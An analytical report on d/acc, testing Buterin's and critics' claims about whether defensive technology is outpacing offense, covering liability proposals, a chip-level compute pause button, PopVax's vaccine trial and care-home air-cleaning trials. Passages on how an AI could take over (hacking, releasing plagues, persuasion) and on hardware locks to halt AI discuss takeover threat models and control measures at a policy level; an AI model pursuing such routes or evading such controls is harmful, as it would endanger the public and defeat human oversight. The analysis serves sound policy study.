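# Has Defensive Technology Kept Up with Offensive AI? Assessments by d/acc Proponents and Their Critics, 2023 to 2026

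## What d/acc claims and what would count as progress

d/acc is a position on technology: people should speed up the technologies that protect against harm, ahead of those that make harm easier, and should prefer protections that don't hand more power to a central authority. Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the Ethereum blockchain, introduced the label in November 2023 in a long essay, *My techno-optimism* (2023). The "d" stood for several words at once (defense, decentralization, democracy, differential), and Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, later settled on "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". The "acc" comes from e/acc, or effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technological progress in general to go faster.

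Entrepreneur First, a startup incubator, uses a related label, def/acc, for a program for defensive companies that it launched in 2024, after Buterin's essay. The incubator paid founders a stipend for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000 in each company. The program emphasizes building defensive products, and puts much less emphasis on who ends up holding power. A firm that sells closed security software to a single government could count as def/acc and still fail Buterin's test.

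Buterin, funders, companies with defensive programs and several critics have since published assessments of the effort's progress. This report covers each assessment in turn and tests its claims against later events.

### What Buterin was answering

In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a "techno-optimist manifesto" calling for renewed enthusiasm for technology and for markets as the way to build it. A month later the board of OpenAI tried to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, and backed down when employees threatened to leave en masse. Buterin saw both episodes as versions of the same argument. Fortune (2023) described his 10,000-word essay as a response to Andreessen, but Buterin was also addressing people who feared AI and wanted someone to control it.

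Buterin agreed with much of Andreessen's manifesto. He argued that delaying technology leads to deaths, and that on a chart of life expectancy even the two world wars look small beside a century of improvement. He disagreed with the manifesto about the direction of technology, and gave two examples of progress that he thought profit alone would not have produced. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels improved so much because decades of worry about the climate brought in engineers and public money.

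Buterin shared the AI safety camp's worry that a superintelligent system could kill everyone, but he also shared its opponents' worry that the usual remedy, giving a single body control over advanced AI, could create an inescapable tyranny. He had asked people on social media whether they would rather see one group monopolize highly advanced AI with a decade's head start, or see everyone wait ten years. In all nine polls, a majority chose to wait. This is weak evidence about the public because, as Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute pointed out in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), one would expect a cryptocurrency founder's followers to dislike central control. The polls do show that d/acc had to offer its audience a way to reduce the danger without putting a single body in charge.

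### Four domains, and the link to free institutions

Buterin sorts physical defensive technology by scale. Large-scale defense includes missile shields, but he is wary of military technology because nobody can be sure who will use it next. He gives priority to resilient infrastructure, such as the Starlink satellites that kept Ukraine online during the war. He also argues that most deaths in a nuclear war would come from broken supply chains rather than blast and radiation, so he considers a town's ability to make its own food and power a form of defense. Small-scale defense means biology: air filters, germ-killing far-ultraviolet light, early detection of outbreaks through wastewater, and vaccines that people can manufacture locally. Balvi, a fund he helped start, pays for open-source projects of this sort.

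He divides defense in the world of information by how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. If someone breaks into a wallet, everybody agrees, and he calls protection against such attacks cyber defense. His examples include secure chips inside phones, browsers that keep web applications away from a user's files, and zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets a person prove a fact, such as her citizenship, without revealing who she is. People agree less easily about scams and disputed news, and he calls protection against those info defense. His favorite example is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter, which attaches a correction to a post when users from across the political spectrum rate the correction as helpful.

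Buterin connects the four with a political claim, that free institutions do better where attack is hard. Switzerland can devolve power to its cantons partly because mountains protect it, and the stateless peoples of Zomia, in highland Southeast Asia, kept their independence in similar terrain. He contrasts these places with the open Eurasian steppe. A few examples can't establish a general law, and mountainous Afghanistan doesn't fit the pattern well. Buterin himself gives Swiss political skill part of the credit.

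His other argument is better and doesn't depend on geography. Communities find it much harder to agree on punishments than on rewards. He learned this from Gitcoin Grants, where small donations steer a shared pot of money toward public goods. When he proposed letting people pay to take money away from a project, many hated the idea. Groups therefore tend to leave decisions about harm to a central board, or they get mob justice. Defensive technology reduces the number of such decisions. A more secure internet gives less reason to violate people's privacy in pursuit of each hacker, and faster vaccines give less reason to go after people who spread a disease. By this argument, a defense that works only through mass surveillance lacks one of the main benefits of defensive technology, however many attacks it stops.

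### Two claims that look like one

The offense-defense balance in a given domain is how hard or expensive it is to attack successfully, compared with preventing or absorbing the attack. Before cannon, for example, a small garrison could hold a walled town while a larger army paid for a long siege. Cannon made sieges shorter and cheaper, which moved the balance toward offense even though the walls had not changed.

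The claim that defensive technology has advanced is absolute, while the claim that it has advanced more than the means of attack is relative. If a town thickens its wall by a foot while the enemy's guns improve more, the first claim is true and the second is false. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, offered a historical case in its summary of a 2024 interview with Buterin. The Mohists of ancient China helped cities build better fortifications, which reduced the toll of invasion until siege technology overcame them.

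Buterin gave a numerical example in his interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours. He imagined an engineered plague in which each infected person infects 18 others, and guessed that indoor filters or ultraviolet light might cut that to nine or fewer without anyone changing their behavior. At nine, the plague would still spread rapidly. An outbreak shrinks only when each case causes fewer than one new case on average, which here would take a cut of more than 94%. For a less contagious virus, with 1.8 new cases per infection, the same halving would end the outbreak. Whether the same equipment is enough depends on what the attacker can make, which is why Buterin also includes vaccines, nasal sprays and early detection.

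Many accounts of progress show that defensive technology has improved and leave the reader to infer that it has improved relative to offense. d/acc has to show the relative improvement, because Buterin's stated aim is to shift the balance toward defense.

### Can one domain make up for another?

Wiblin asked Buterin about an objection from Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for work in cryptography. Dai argued that AI will speed up every line of research at once, and that if even one of them favors attackers, that may be enough to destabilize or end the world. Buterin answered that an offense-dominant domain "by itself isn't a failure condition", because domains that favor defense can compensate. He said that cannon beat castles, but it isn't clear that physical warfare as a whole favors attackers more today than it did 1,000 years ago.

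A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* objected that strong cyber defense does nothing against a biological weapon, and that physical warfare hugely favors offense once nuclear weapons are counted. The second objection is awkward for Buterin, who had himself called nuclear weapons offense-favoring in the essay.

Both of them can be right, depending on the route an attack takes. If an attacker gets past a weak defense 90% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time, and he must break both, he succeeds in about 9% of attempts, so the strong defense has made up for the weak one. If breaking either is enough, he picks the weak one and succeeds 90% of the time. Buterin's best example is of the first kind. He said that fixing computer security would defeat a whole class of disaster scenarios, those in which a superintelligent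 AI has to hack its way to power. The commenter's example is of the second kind, because a person can release a biological virus without breaking into any computer. A strong defense can also make up for a weak one by limiting the damage. If Buterin is right about supply chains, local food production would save many of the people who would otherwise starve because of a war, even though it can't stop a warhead.

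He did not say which domains can compensate for which others, or by what date the overall balance has to be favorable. He also thought that mature technology might treat defenders fairly but that the transition could be rough, because sudden jumps in capability tempt people to abandon diplomacy and take what they want. This makes d/acc hard to refute or confirm. If a critic shows that pathogens have become easier to build, supporters can reply that other domains will compensate or that the end state will be fine. Nor does evidence of safer phones show that defenses against pathogens have improved. An assessment can be tested only if it specifies a domain, a route of attack and a period.

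### Four kinds of evidence

Published accounts of progress draw on measures of very different strength. Buterin's own early statements happen to contain one of each.

Input measures count money and effort. In 2021 Buterin gave a large holding of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, to CryptoRelief, a Covid relief group in India. He expected it to raise $25 million at most. The group cashed out 470 million USDC, a token worth a dollar, spent more than half of it on Covid response and Indian medical infrastructure, and passed another part to Balvi. The sum is a measure of effort and very weak evidence of how many infections anyone prevented.

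Adoption measures count how many people use a tool. Zupass, an application that lets people hold tickets and memberships and privately prove things about them, had hundreds of users at Zuzalu, a 2023 gathering in Montenegro, and later thousands at the Devconnect conference. People will evidently use such a tool when organizers build an event around it. The user counts don't show whether it would withstand a determined attacker, since few such attackers target conference tickets.

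Outcome measures count harm suffered or prevented. Buterin observed that anyone who could break into the owners' wallets could steal hundreds of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, and that most of it had gone unstolen for over a decade, though thieves took more than he would like. Of his examples, this one bears most directly on safety. But the record ends in 2023, so it can't show what happens once attackers have much better tools than they had then.

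Capability measures test what an AI system can do under set conditions. The oldest is the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text messages with an unseen partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. Buterin told Wiblin that one could reasonably say AI passed it in 2022 or 2023. If so, scammers can now use software to converse with their victims, which matters for info defense. The test does not measure outcomes, such as how many people lose their savings to these scams.

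The easiest mistake is to compare different kinds of evidence, such as a steep rise in AI test scores and a list of defensive grants, because the scores may overstate what attackers do in practice and the grants may overstate what defenders have achieved. Relabeling can also inflate counts of inputs and adoption. Buterin said of his own community that when he praises something on his blog, people tend to redescribe what they were already doing as part of his vision, with perhaps 10% change in behavior and 90% relabeling. Growth in the number of projects that call themselves d/acc could therefore reflect little change in what people are doing.

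### Nielsen's questions

Nielsen wrote his notes within days of the essay. He praised Buterin for managing tensions that other visions of technology deny, and called the essay a thoughtful account of what it means to take differential technology development (deliberately choosing which technologies come first) seriously. Because his questions start from agreement, they are more useful than most hostile criticism.

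Nielsen asked who would pay for defensive technology. Safety is often a public good. It benefits people who never bought it, so markets supply too little of it. The makers of the Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and Nielsen thought the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. Buterin had said that the profit motive alone won't pick the right technologies, but not how to change the market so that it would. When a similar complaint came up in the interview, he replied that many builders aren't pure profit-maximizers and that ideas can influence what they choose to build. That may be enough for software that enthusiasts write in their spare time, but it helps less with putting air filters in every office. Buterin's own account of air filters supports Nielsen. He says that everyone agrees in theory that indoor air matters,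 but that the work isn't getting done, even though the whole set of neglected measures might need at most $5 billion of government money.

Nielsen also doubted that anyone can sort technologies cleanly into offensive and defensive. Countries with nuclear weapons have described them as defensive, and a group can kill people by withholding a vaccine. He found it easier to ask whose interest a technology serves, though even that gets tricky. Buterin had conceded in the essay that borderline cases would be ambiguous, and compared this to arguments about the word "freedom", which don't make freedom worthless. This is a fair defense of the principle, but it helps less with measuring progress, because the result can depend on whether a dual-use tool is counted as offensive or defensive.

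He was more pessimistic than Buterin about decentralization. Anyone may modify an open-source browser, but in practice only a tiny fraction of the world's population has the skill and time to do so, and everyone else uses what the toolmakers give them. Counting users would not measure this, since a million people can use an open tool without gaining any say over it.

Nielsen added his largest worry in an update a day later. He wrote that people have usually responded more strongly to dangerous technologies as the threat grew, as with the ozone hole, and he read d/acc as a way to strengthen that feedback loop. But there may be "recipes for ruin", technologies that could threaten civilization and that almost anyone could make once they knew how. The only sensible policy he could see against those was never to learn the recipe, and d/acc has no method for that. If such recipes exist, the compensation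 argument also fails, because someone who has one doesn't need to go through any domain where defense is strong. Nielsen did not claim to know whether they exist. In the interview, the closest point Wiblin raised was Dai's objection, and Buterin conceded that it might become clear over the next decade that specific sectors also have to slow down.

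## Buterin's review of January 2025

Buterin had conceded to Wiblin that some sectors might have to slow down. In January 2025, a little over a year after the first essay, he published a long follow-up that discussed this possibility in detail. He listed what had gone well since the first essay in only one sentence.

Buterin wrote that the work was "bearing fruit". He pointed to open-source vaccines that outsiders can verify, growing recognition of healthy indoor air, the continued success of Community Notes, and a breakout year for prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices serve as forecasts. He also listed open-source medical imaging, a full day of d/acc talks at the Ethereum developer conference Devcon, zero-knowledge proofs in government ID and social media, and account abstraction, which lets a program rather than a single secret key control spending from an Ethereum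 wallet.

| Buterin's claim | Kind of evidence | Offensive trend it needs beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Progress on open-source vaccines | Input | How quickly someone can design and make a new pathogen |
| Growing recognition of clean indoor air | Opinion, which comes before adoption | How contagious an engineered virus could be |
| Success of Community Notes | Adoption | Volume and quality of AI-written falsehoods |
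| Breakout year for prediction markets | Adoption | Cost of manipulating a price or misleading traders |
| Zero-knowledge proofs in ID and social media | Adoption | How often AI gets past other identity checks |
| Account abstraction in wallets | Adoption | Share of cryptocurrency that thieves take |
| Open-source imaging tools | Input | None, since the benefit is medical |
| The d/acc day at Devcon | Input | None |

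None of the eight items is an outcome, and Buterin didn't compare any of them with the growth of offense. His 2023 essay had at least one outcome measure, the amount of cryptocurrency that thieves could have stolen but mostly hadn't. He didn't update it, although blockchains are public records and he could have counted another year of thefts. Recognition that clean air matters is even weaker evidence of progress than adoption, because an office manager can accept that viruses travel through the air and still not buy a filter.

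The imaging tools are on the list because Buterin had widened d/acc. He added an axis labeled "survive vs thrive" and argued that tools that protect people often also improve their lives. This argument works well for solar panels and batteries, which provide cheap power and keep a town running when the grid fails, but less well for a scanner that finds cancers, which does nothing to stop an attacker. Under the wider definition, almost any good technology can count as progress for d/acc.

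Buterin came closest to discussing offense near the end, in a list of reasons for hope. He wrote that much better cybersecurity had become possible because of improvements in formal verification (machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification), sandboxes that isolate a program from the rest of a computer, and secure chips. Most people, however, hadn't installed these protections. He also welcomed the fact that software had become much easier to write and biotechnology much more accessible. But attackers write software too, and accessible biotechnology is why people worry about engineered plagues. Whether these changes help defenders more than attackers is the main question for d/acc, and he didn't address it.

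Buterin did not claim that d/acc had caused the progress. He wrote that people who had worked on these technologies for years were becoming aware of each other, which implies that much of the work is older than the label. He also noted that some people who called themselves d/acc described their focus as "OFFENSE", while others cared about decentralized AI but not much about defense.

### The d/acc day at Devcon

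Buterin gave the conference day more space than any other sign of progress. He helped organize the event, which took place on November 14, 2024. Devcon's *d/acc Discovery Day*, the plan for the event, states that the organizers wanted experts from different fields to share ideas and hoped to inspire "actionable outcomes" and new projects. The confirmed speakers included people from two of the successes on Buterin's list, the prediction market Polymarket and Community Notes.

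Buterin judged the day by whether the audience cared about fields other than their own. He contrasted it with the long operas he had sat through at school, knowing he was supposed to appreciate them, and wrote that people seemed to enjoy these talks. He concluded that d/acc was succeeding at building a broad coalition and that this alone showed the value of the idea. This is an organizer's impression of his own event. A coalition may well matter, since every proposal later in the post needs political support, but the organizers had hoped for projects, and he named none that started there.

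The day ended with a half-hour discussion, Buterin, Hanson and Dourado's *d/acc closing panel* (2024). Robin Hanson is an economist who has promoted betting markets for decades, and Eli Dourado is chief economist at the Abundance Institute. Each also gave a talk at the conference that bears on Buterin's review, which came out seven weeks later. Dourado (2024), in *The political economy of d/acc*, argued that the dynamics behind d/acc aren't new, because economic history is full of public goods that private people provided. This is a more hopeful answer to Nielsen's question about who pays, but how far it helps depends on the public good. Private owners ran many British lighthouses, the textbook case, but they had the right to charge passing ships, and nobody can charge people for not catching a disease.

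### Is there enough time?

Critics from the AI safety community had told Buterin that his plan would be fine if strong AI were half a century away. They thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, was probably about three years away, with superintelligence another three years after that. On that schedule, they argued, people have to slow down bad technology as well as speed up good technology, with regulations that may upset the powerful. Buterin called this the most compelling argument against his first essay. He admitted that the essay had offered only vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence.

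Buterin wrote that superintelligence might take five years or fifty, and did not adopt the short timeline himself. He asked what regulation he would support in the least convenient world, where the risk is high and superintelligence is perhaps five years away.

Buterin's own picture of success fits the longer timeline much better. The post opens with a story set in 2042, in which a dangerous new virus appears. Prediction markets give early warning, and people carry pocket air testers that detect it. About 60% of them wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay home when they test positive. Because filters already clean most indoor air, each case soon causes fewer than one new case, and the outbreak ends in two months. If the critics are right about dates, superintelligence will arrive around 2031, about eleven years before the story is set. The 2042 date is only an illustration, but Buterin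 gave no earlier date by which defenses would be ready.

The story also shows how much defense he is asking for. Even if the rules worked perfectly for everyone who followed them, 60% compliance could cut the spread by at most 60%. For the outbreak to shrink, the filters must therefore already have brought the virus below 2.5 new infections per case. Filters would have cut the plague he discussed with Wiblin only to nine new infections per case, and 60% compliance would then leave 3.6, so that outbreak would keep growing until the vaccine arrived.

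Hanson (2024), in *Public epistemics and futarchy*, wrote that he began outlining his vision of betting markets 35 years earlier, but that substantial trials on blockchains, especially in governance, had come only in the last year. Gambling laws explain part of the delay, and AI may shorten the engineering in other fields. But laws, habits and institutions also slow the adoption of air filters and vaccines, and better engineering doesn't remove those obstacles.

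### Making people pay for insecurity

Buterin first explained why regulation worried him. His main example was SB-1047, a California bill that never became law. It would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to fine-tune (adapt by further training). He disagreed with those who saw the bill as a threat to open source, because even Meta's Llama 3 was probably under the threshold. He objected that lawmakers had fitted it to the technology of the time. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just trained a top-quality model for $6 million, and newer models such as OpenAI's o1 were moving costs from training to use. He also thought a military was the most likely cause of a superintelligence disaster, and governments normally exempt their militaries from safety rules.

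If a developer can build a top model for $6 million, many more people can afford to build one, including people with bad intentions. The $6 million figure is the post's best evidence on the growth of offense, although Buterin didn't present it that way.

His milder proposal is liability, the right to sue whoever is responsible for harm. He prefers it to detailed rules because it doesn't rest on a guess about how companies will train models next year. He went through the people a court might hold responsible:

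- Users decide what an AI does, so they have the clearest link to the harm. If they had to pay, they would want tools that respond closely to their intentions, and would avoid systems that act on their own. Many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe. Buterin replied that the average customer of an AI company could, so companies would still want to sell products that keep their customers out of court.
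- Deployers, the companies that offer AI as a service, have the money and much influence over safety. An open model may have no such company behind it, but he expected the most powerful models to be closed anyway.
- Developers build the models. Open models raise the same difficulty, though anyone who wants to misuse one usually has to fine-tune it, which slows them down a little. He compared liability here to a tax on control. A company that gives up control of its model owes nothing, and one that keeps control must use some of it for the public's purposes.
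- Owners of equipment that an AI hijacks, for instance by hacking, would also pay if it used the equipment to do catastrophic harm.

The last idea is the most original and the closest to d/acc. A hospital or laboratory that leaves its machines open to attack now puts everyone else at risk at little cost to itself. If it had to pay for what an intruder did with those machines, it would have a reason to buy better defenses. This answers Nielsen better than Buterin's earlier remark that many builders care about more than profit, because it creates customers for defensive products without asking governments to choose them. It also needs no central body to watch anyone.

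But a lawsuit comes after the damage. The threat of one works when the harm is large enough to bankrupt a careless firm but small enough that courts survive, and superintelligence disasters may be too large for that. Buterin conceded that liability doesn't reach militaries and others above the law. Passing a law, settling the early cases and replacing insecure equipment also take time, which is a serious problem if the whole period is five years.

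### A pause button in the hardware

In case stronger measures were needed, Buterin proposed developing the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He thought a year in what he called "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work, but he gave no evidence for that ratio.

The simpler way to enforce the pause is to require owners to register AI hardware and to verify its location. In the more elaborate version, makers of industrial AI hardware build in a trusted chip, and the hardware runs only if the chip receives three signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. The signatures are the same for every machine, so nobody can authorize one machine without authorizing all of them. When warning signs appear, any one of the bodies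 can stop the world's large AI systems within about a week by withholding its signature, and a government that wanted to prevent the pause would have to win over all three.

The design addresses several of his own worries. Militaries can't easily get an exemption, because the machines enforce the rule and everyone gets the same signatures. Stopping short of 100% spares laptops and avoids harsh measures against small countries. He counted the annoyance of having to go online every week as an advantage, because it would make people resist extending the scheme to consumer devices.

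Still, three organizations would be able to switch off most of the world's AI, and the movement set out to avoid that kind of central power. Equal treatment limits abuse, because no organization could use the switch against a rival and spare its friends, but it also means that defenders would lose their machines along with everyone else. Buterin counted AI among the tools that would speed up defensive work, and the pause would take away most of that help during the extra years it is meant to give defenders.

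The proposal also depends on hardware that nobody had installed. If the world's stock of AI computing power doubled every year, owners never retired a machine, and every new machine had the lock from some date on, unlocked machines would fall below 10% of the stock after about 3.3 years and below 1% after about 6.6. With five years to go, the law and the factories would have to be ready within 20 months for even the 90% cut to be possible. Faster growth would shorten the wait, and inspectors could cover some older machines.

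DeepSeek's $6 million model is also a problem for the proposal. If a company can match a $100 million model for $6 million, it has made up for a roughly 17-fold cut in spending, and a 90% cut in computing power is only tenfold. Buterin would probably answer that quality depends most on computing power early in a new paradigm, before anyone has found ways to use less of it. That is plausible, and a first superintelligence might well be such a case, but the pause would then be much weaker against imitators.

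After Buterin proposed the button, a critic on social media called it naive without military enforcement, which "clearly won't happen". According to Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, Buterin agreed that it would be a daunting task, but argued that most proposals for dealing with strong AI are hard and that this one is easier than other pauses. He said governments would make the critical decisions before the dangerous period began, and a cheater would then have to spend months manufacturing new hardware instead of secretly flipping a few switches. This is a good answer on cheating, but it doesn't address the critic's other point, that someone has to make governments and chip makers accept the lock.

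The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction by default, wants a similar but much longer pause. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, proposed that countries build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development. The halt would last until researchers could justify confidence that work might safely resume, which might take decades. They conceded that the plan would be difficult to carry out. The two proposals require many of the same means, but Buterin expects defensive technology to be ready, or at least much further along, when the pause ends. Barnett and Scher don't expect that, because biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against.

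In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to the construction of large AI data centers. Basu reported in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call* that Buterin disagreed and, nearly a year after his review, was still recommending that people start building a pause button for later use instead of slowing down now.

By March 2026, Buterin seemed less confident that the timing could be steered. That month he debated Guillaume Verdon, who promotes e/acc under the name Beff Jezos, on a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026). According to Coinlive, Buterin said that reaching AGI in eight years would be safer than in four, and that a four-year delay was worthwhile but a four-hundred-year delay was unacceptable. He also questioned whether humanity is able to choose the eight-year path, an ability that the pause in his review depends on.

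### Five years from supercomputer to laptop

Buterin called both liability and the pause "temporary stopgaps" because a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer could do about five years earlier. If a data center can run a dangerous system in 2030, many individuals can run one in 2035 on their own machines, which the lock by design doesn't cover. A two-year pause beginning in 2030 would use up two of those five years unless it also slowed the progress of small machines. It might, since much of that progress begins in large laboratories.

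Buterin argued that lasting protection has to come from defensive technology, and he identified the kinds needed by asking how an AI could take over the world. It could hack computers, which calls for cyber defense; release a plague, which calls for biological defense; or persuade people to trust it or to distrust each other, which calls for info defense.

This is the most useful part of the review for anyone who wants to measure progress, because it ties each defense to a route of attack and implies a deadline. The list of routes is incomplete. A few paragraphs earlier, Buterin wrote that a military would be the most likely source of a disaster. An AI that an army has put in charge of its weapons already has power without hacking anything or releasing a plague.

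### Who owns the leading projects

Buterin, though a supporter of d/acc, admitted in the review that the leading projects in most d/acc areas are proprietary. His examples were vaccines, brain-computer interfaces, wristbands and eye trackers that read a person's intentions, anti-aging medicine, and hardware. He thought that secrecy damages public trust, and that companies competing to own an industry lose sight of whether the technology will arrive in time to protect anyone.

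Buterin's definition of d/acc includes both defense and the spreading of power, and by his own account the field was mostly losing on the second. His opening list includes "progress in verifiable open-source vaccines," but "the leading vaccines are proprietary," so the list alone gives the wrong impression. As a remedy, he proposed better funding for public goods, because open projects often have no way to charge the people they help.

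A sympathetic reader who had reached similar ideas independently went further in a March 2025 reply. The reader argued that large groups can build everything small groups can and more, so much technology that looks decentralized is made centrally and only its use is decentralized. A family can own a solar panel, for example, but only a large industry can make one. This weakens Buterin's claim that solar power and batteries are "amazing" for decentralization, but only partly, because a rooftop panel keeps working for decades after a supplier turns hostile. His pause button also depends on concentrated production, since no lock on industrial AI chips would hold if small workshops could make the chips.

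The reader had two more doubts, both about whether defense can win at all. A small lead in intelligence might give a very large lead in offensive power, so offense might overtake defense while AI is improving rapidly. Destroying a place has also always been easier than keeping it in order, which is why countries rely on threats of retaliation more than on shields. The first doubt is serious, because the review gives no reason to expect defenses to keep pace during such a jump, only a way to postpone it. The second is weaker, because it fits bombs well, but the ease of causing explosions doesn't make a flawless program easier to break into. The reader also granted that information is easy to copy and hard to destroy, which favors the defender.

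### What would have shown the review wrong

Most of the progress claims in the review are too vague to be proven wrong. Recognition can grow, and Community Notes can keep doing well, even in a year when attackers gain far more than defenders. Several of the claims could have been proven wrong within months if they had included a number and a date. The wallet claim would have been wrong if thieves had taken a larger share of all cryptocurrency in 2025 than in 2024 despite the new wallet programs. The claim about air would have been wrong if people who accepted the case for clean air had left their buildings unchanged. The test for the d/acc day was whether anyone who met there had started a project within a year.

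The plan for short timelines has firmer tests. It fails if a dangerous system appears before locked machines make up 90% of the world's AI computing power, or if a developer can build one with the 1% to 10% that a pause leaves running. The five-year gap is the easiest part to check, because anyone can run a model with published parameters on a laptop and compare it with models that needed a data center a few years earlier. If the gap turned out to be two years, a two-year pause would end at about the time the capability reached ordinary laptops anyway.

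## The biological and information claims, checked

Four of the signs of progress Buterin listed in January 2025 concern biology or information: open-source vaccines, healthy indoor air, Community Notes and prediction markets. He gave no figures for any of them. Since then, a company has begun a human trial, researchers have tested clean air in care homes on two continents, and others have measured how much AI helps attackers.

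### A vaccine in its first volunteers

The vaccine project is almost certainly PopVax, a startup in Hyderabad, India, that Buterin's fund Balvi supports. Two months before the review, its founder gave a talk at the same Devcon conference in nearly the same words as the review. Sankaran (2024), in *Verifiable Open Source Vaccines to Save Millions of Lives*, argued that big drug companies have no interest in vaccines against hepatitis C, strep A and tuberculosis, and that even if such vaccines existed, growing distrust might keep many people from taking them. According to Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs PopVax's Open-Source COVID Vaccine Push*, Buterin later presented the company's first vaccine as d/acc in practice, because an open design lets the whole world help make a vaccine and understand what it does.

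That vaccine, PVX-001, is an RNA vaccine against a broad range of Covid variants. Mint's *Biotech startup PopVax begins human trials of fridge-stable covid vaccine* reports that it should keep for at least nine months in an ordinary refrigerator, whereas some of the first mRNA vaccines needed −20°C or −80°C. Sankaran told the newspaper that India, like many countries in Africa and South America, can't easily distribute a vaccine that has to stay at −20°C. PopVax plans to give PVX-001 to 36 healthy adults in Melbourne, and by 6 October it had dosed 14 and reported no serious side effects.

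A phase 1 trial mainly tests for harm, and 14 people is a small number even for that. If a vaccine seriously harmed one person in six, there would be about an 8% chance of seeing no case among 14. The trial can't show whether the vaccine protects people. If one unvaccinated adult in 20 caught Covid during the study, there would be about two cases among 36 people, too few for a useful comparison.

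The vaccine isn't open yet, either. PopVax has promised to publish the design once phase 1 ends, but until then outsiders have to trust the company, as they would with a commercial vaccine. A factory elsewhere would need both the RNA sequence and PopVax's own formulation of lipids, the fatty particles that carry the RNA into cells. The long shelf life comes from that formulation, so much will depend on whether PopVax publishes it.

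Conventional developers have reached human trials too. According to the Institute for Protein Design's *First vaccine targeting SARS virus family enters human trials* (2026), the South Korean company SK bioscience is testing a vaccine meant to protect against several strains of the Covid virus and related coronaviruses that could cause new outbreaks. PopVax, a small open-source company, deserves credit for roughly keeping pace with a large one, but the world would be getting broad coronavirus vaccines even without d/acc.

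PopVax has shown neither adoption nor protection so far. A later trial would show protection if vaccinated people fell ill less often. For d/acc, the more telling test would be whether a second manufacturer could make a working batch from the published design, and how many weeks it took. Sankaran says vaccine designs from the first SARS outbreak gave the Covid vaccines a head start, and he wants PVX-001 to do the same for the next coronavirus. PVX-001 would do little against a pathogen from another family.

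### Clean air in care homes

Buterin claimed only that people increasingly recognize the value of healthy indoor air. The claim matters for defense if clean air prevents infections. Care homes are a good place to test this because residents are frail and spend most of their time indoors.

Hay, Brierley and colleagues (2026), in *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes*, gave English care homes portable HEPA filters, which trap very fine particles, and compared their infections over a winter with those in homes without the filters. Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025), in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, tested appliances that use ultraviolet light to kill germs in passing air. In each of four Australian homes, they ran the appliances in one half for six weeks, paused for two weeks,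 and then swapped the halves, seven times over. Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026), in *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, tested the far-ultraviolet light that Buterin favors, which can shine on a whole room while people are in it. They put lamps in two Danish homes and compared them with ten others.

| Trial | Equipment | Comparison | Infection rate relative to control (95% interval) |
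|---|---|---|---|
| Hay and colleagues | Portable HEPA filters in communal rooms and bedrooms | 91 homes, randomized | 0.92 (0.64 to 1.33) |
| Shoubridge and colleagues | 179 ultraviolet appliances in communal areas | 4 homes, randomized halves | 0.91 (0.77 to 1.09) |
| Kristensen and colleagues | 30 far-UVC lamps in communal rooms | 1 home against 10, not randomized | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.34) |
| Kristensen and colleagues | 96 far-UVC lamps in communal rooms and bedrooms | 1 home against 10, not randomized | 0.69 (0.23 to 2.07) |

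Both randomized trials found about 8% or 9% fewer infections, but both intervals include a ratio of 1, which means no difference. Buterin had told Wiblin he guessed that filters or ultraviolet light might halve the number of people each patient infects. The filter trial's interval goes no lower than 0.64, so the filters probably didn't halve infections in these homes. This doesn't quite test his guess, because staff and visitors bring in some infections and residents catch others by touch.

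Hay and colleagues concluded that care homes should carry on with their existing precautions. In *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?*, CIDRAP News reported that several air scientists thought this went too far. Joseph Allen of Harvard and Linsey Marr of Virginia Tech separately estimated that the filters changed the air in a room only once or twice an hour, while the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends five changes. Each bedroom unit delivered 60 cubic meters of clean air an hour. In a room of 15 square meters with a 2.4-meter ceiling, that makes 1.7 changes, which is consistent with their estimates. Reaching five would take three units, with three times the noise.

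It is also unclear how long the filters ran. Hay and colleagues reported that 96% of residents had a filter in use at 20% or more of the checks, a threshold Allen called very low. Homes had agreed to take part only if the trial did not add to staff workload. One resident repeatedly turned off the nearest purifier because he disliked the waste of electricity, and another urinated into his. Hay replied that the trial shows how filters are likely to perform in real care homes, which have difficulty keeping equipment running.

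Allen and Marr are right that the trial provides little evidence about whether clean air prevents infection, but Hay has good evidence that handing out portable filters doesn't do much. For d/acc, whether handing out filters works is the more important question. Buterin likes air filters because they protect people without anyone having to change their behavior, but somebody has to leave a plug-in filter on and put up with the noise. Equipment built into the ceiling might avoid that problem. The trial did find a hint of benefit when counting only infections that came with physical or mental decline. There were 84 with filters and 124 without, a ratio of 0.67, although this interval too includes no effect (0.41 to 1.10).

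Shoubridge and colleagues chose a sample that would probably detect a 50% cut in infections, so they were likely to miss a small one. When they later modeled the weekly trend across the whole study, the halves with ultraviolet light had 12.2% fewer infections, a statistically significant difference. They chose that analysis after the trial had run longer than planned, which makes it weaker evidence than the comparison they had specified in advance. A 12% cut would still be worth having in a care home if the appliances are cheap to run, but it would do little to stop a pandemic.

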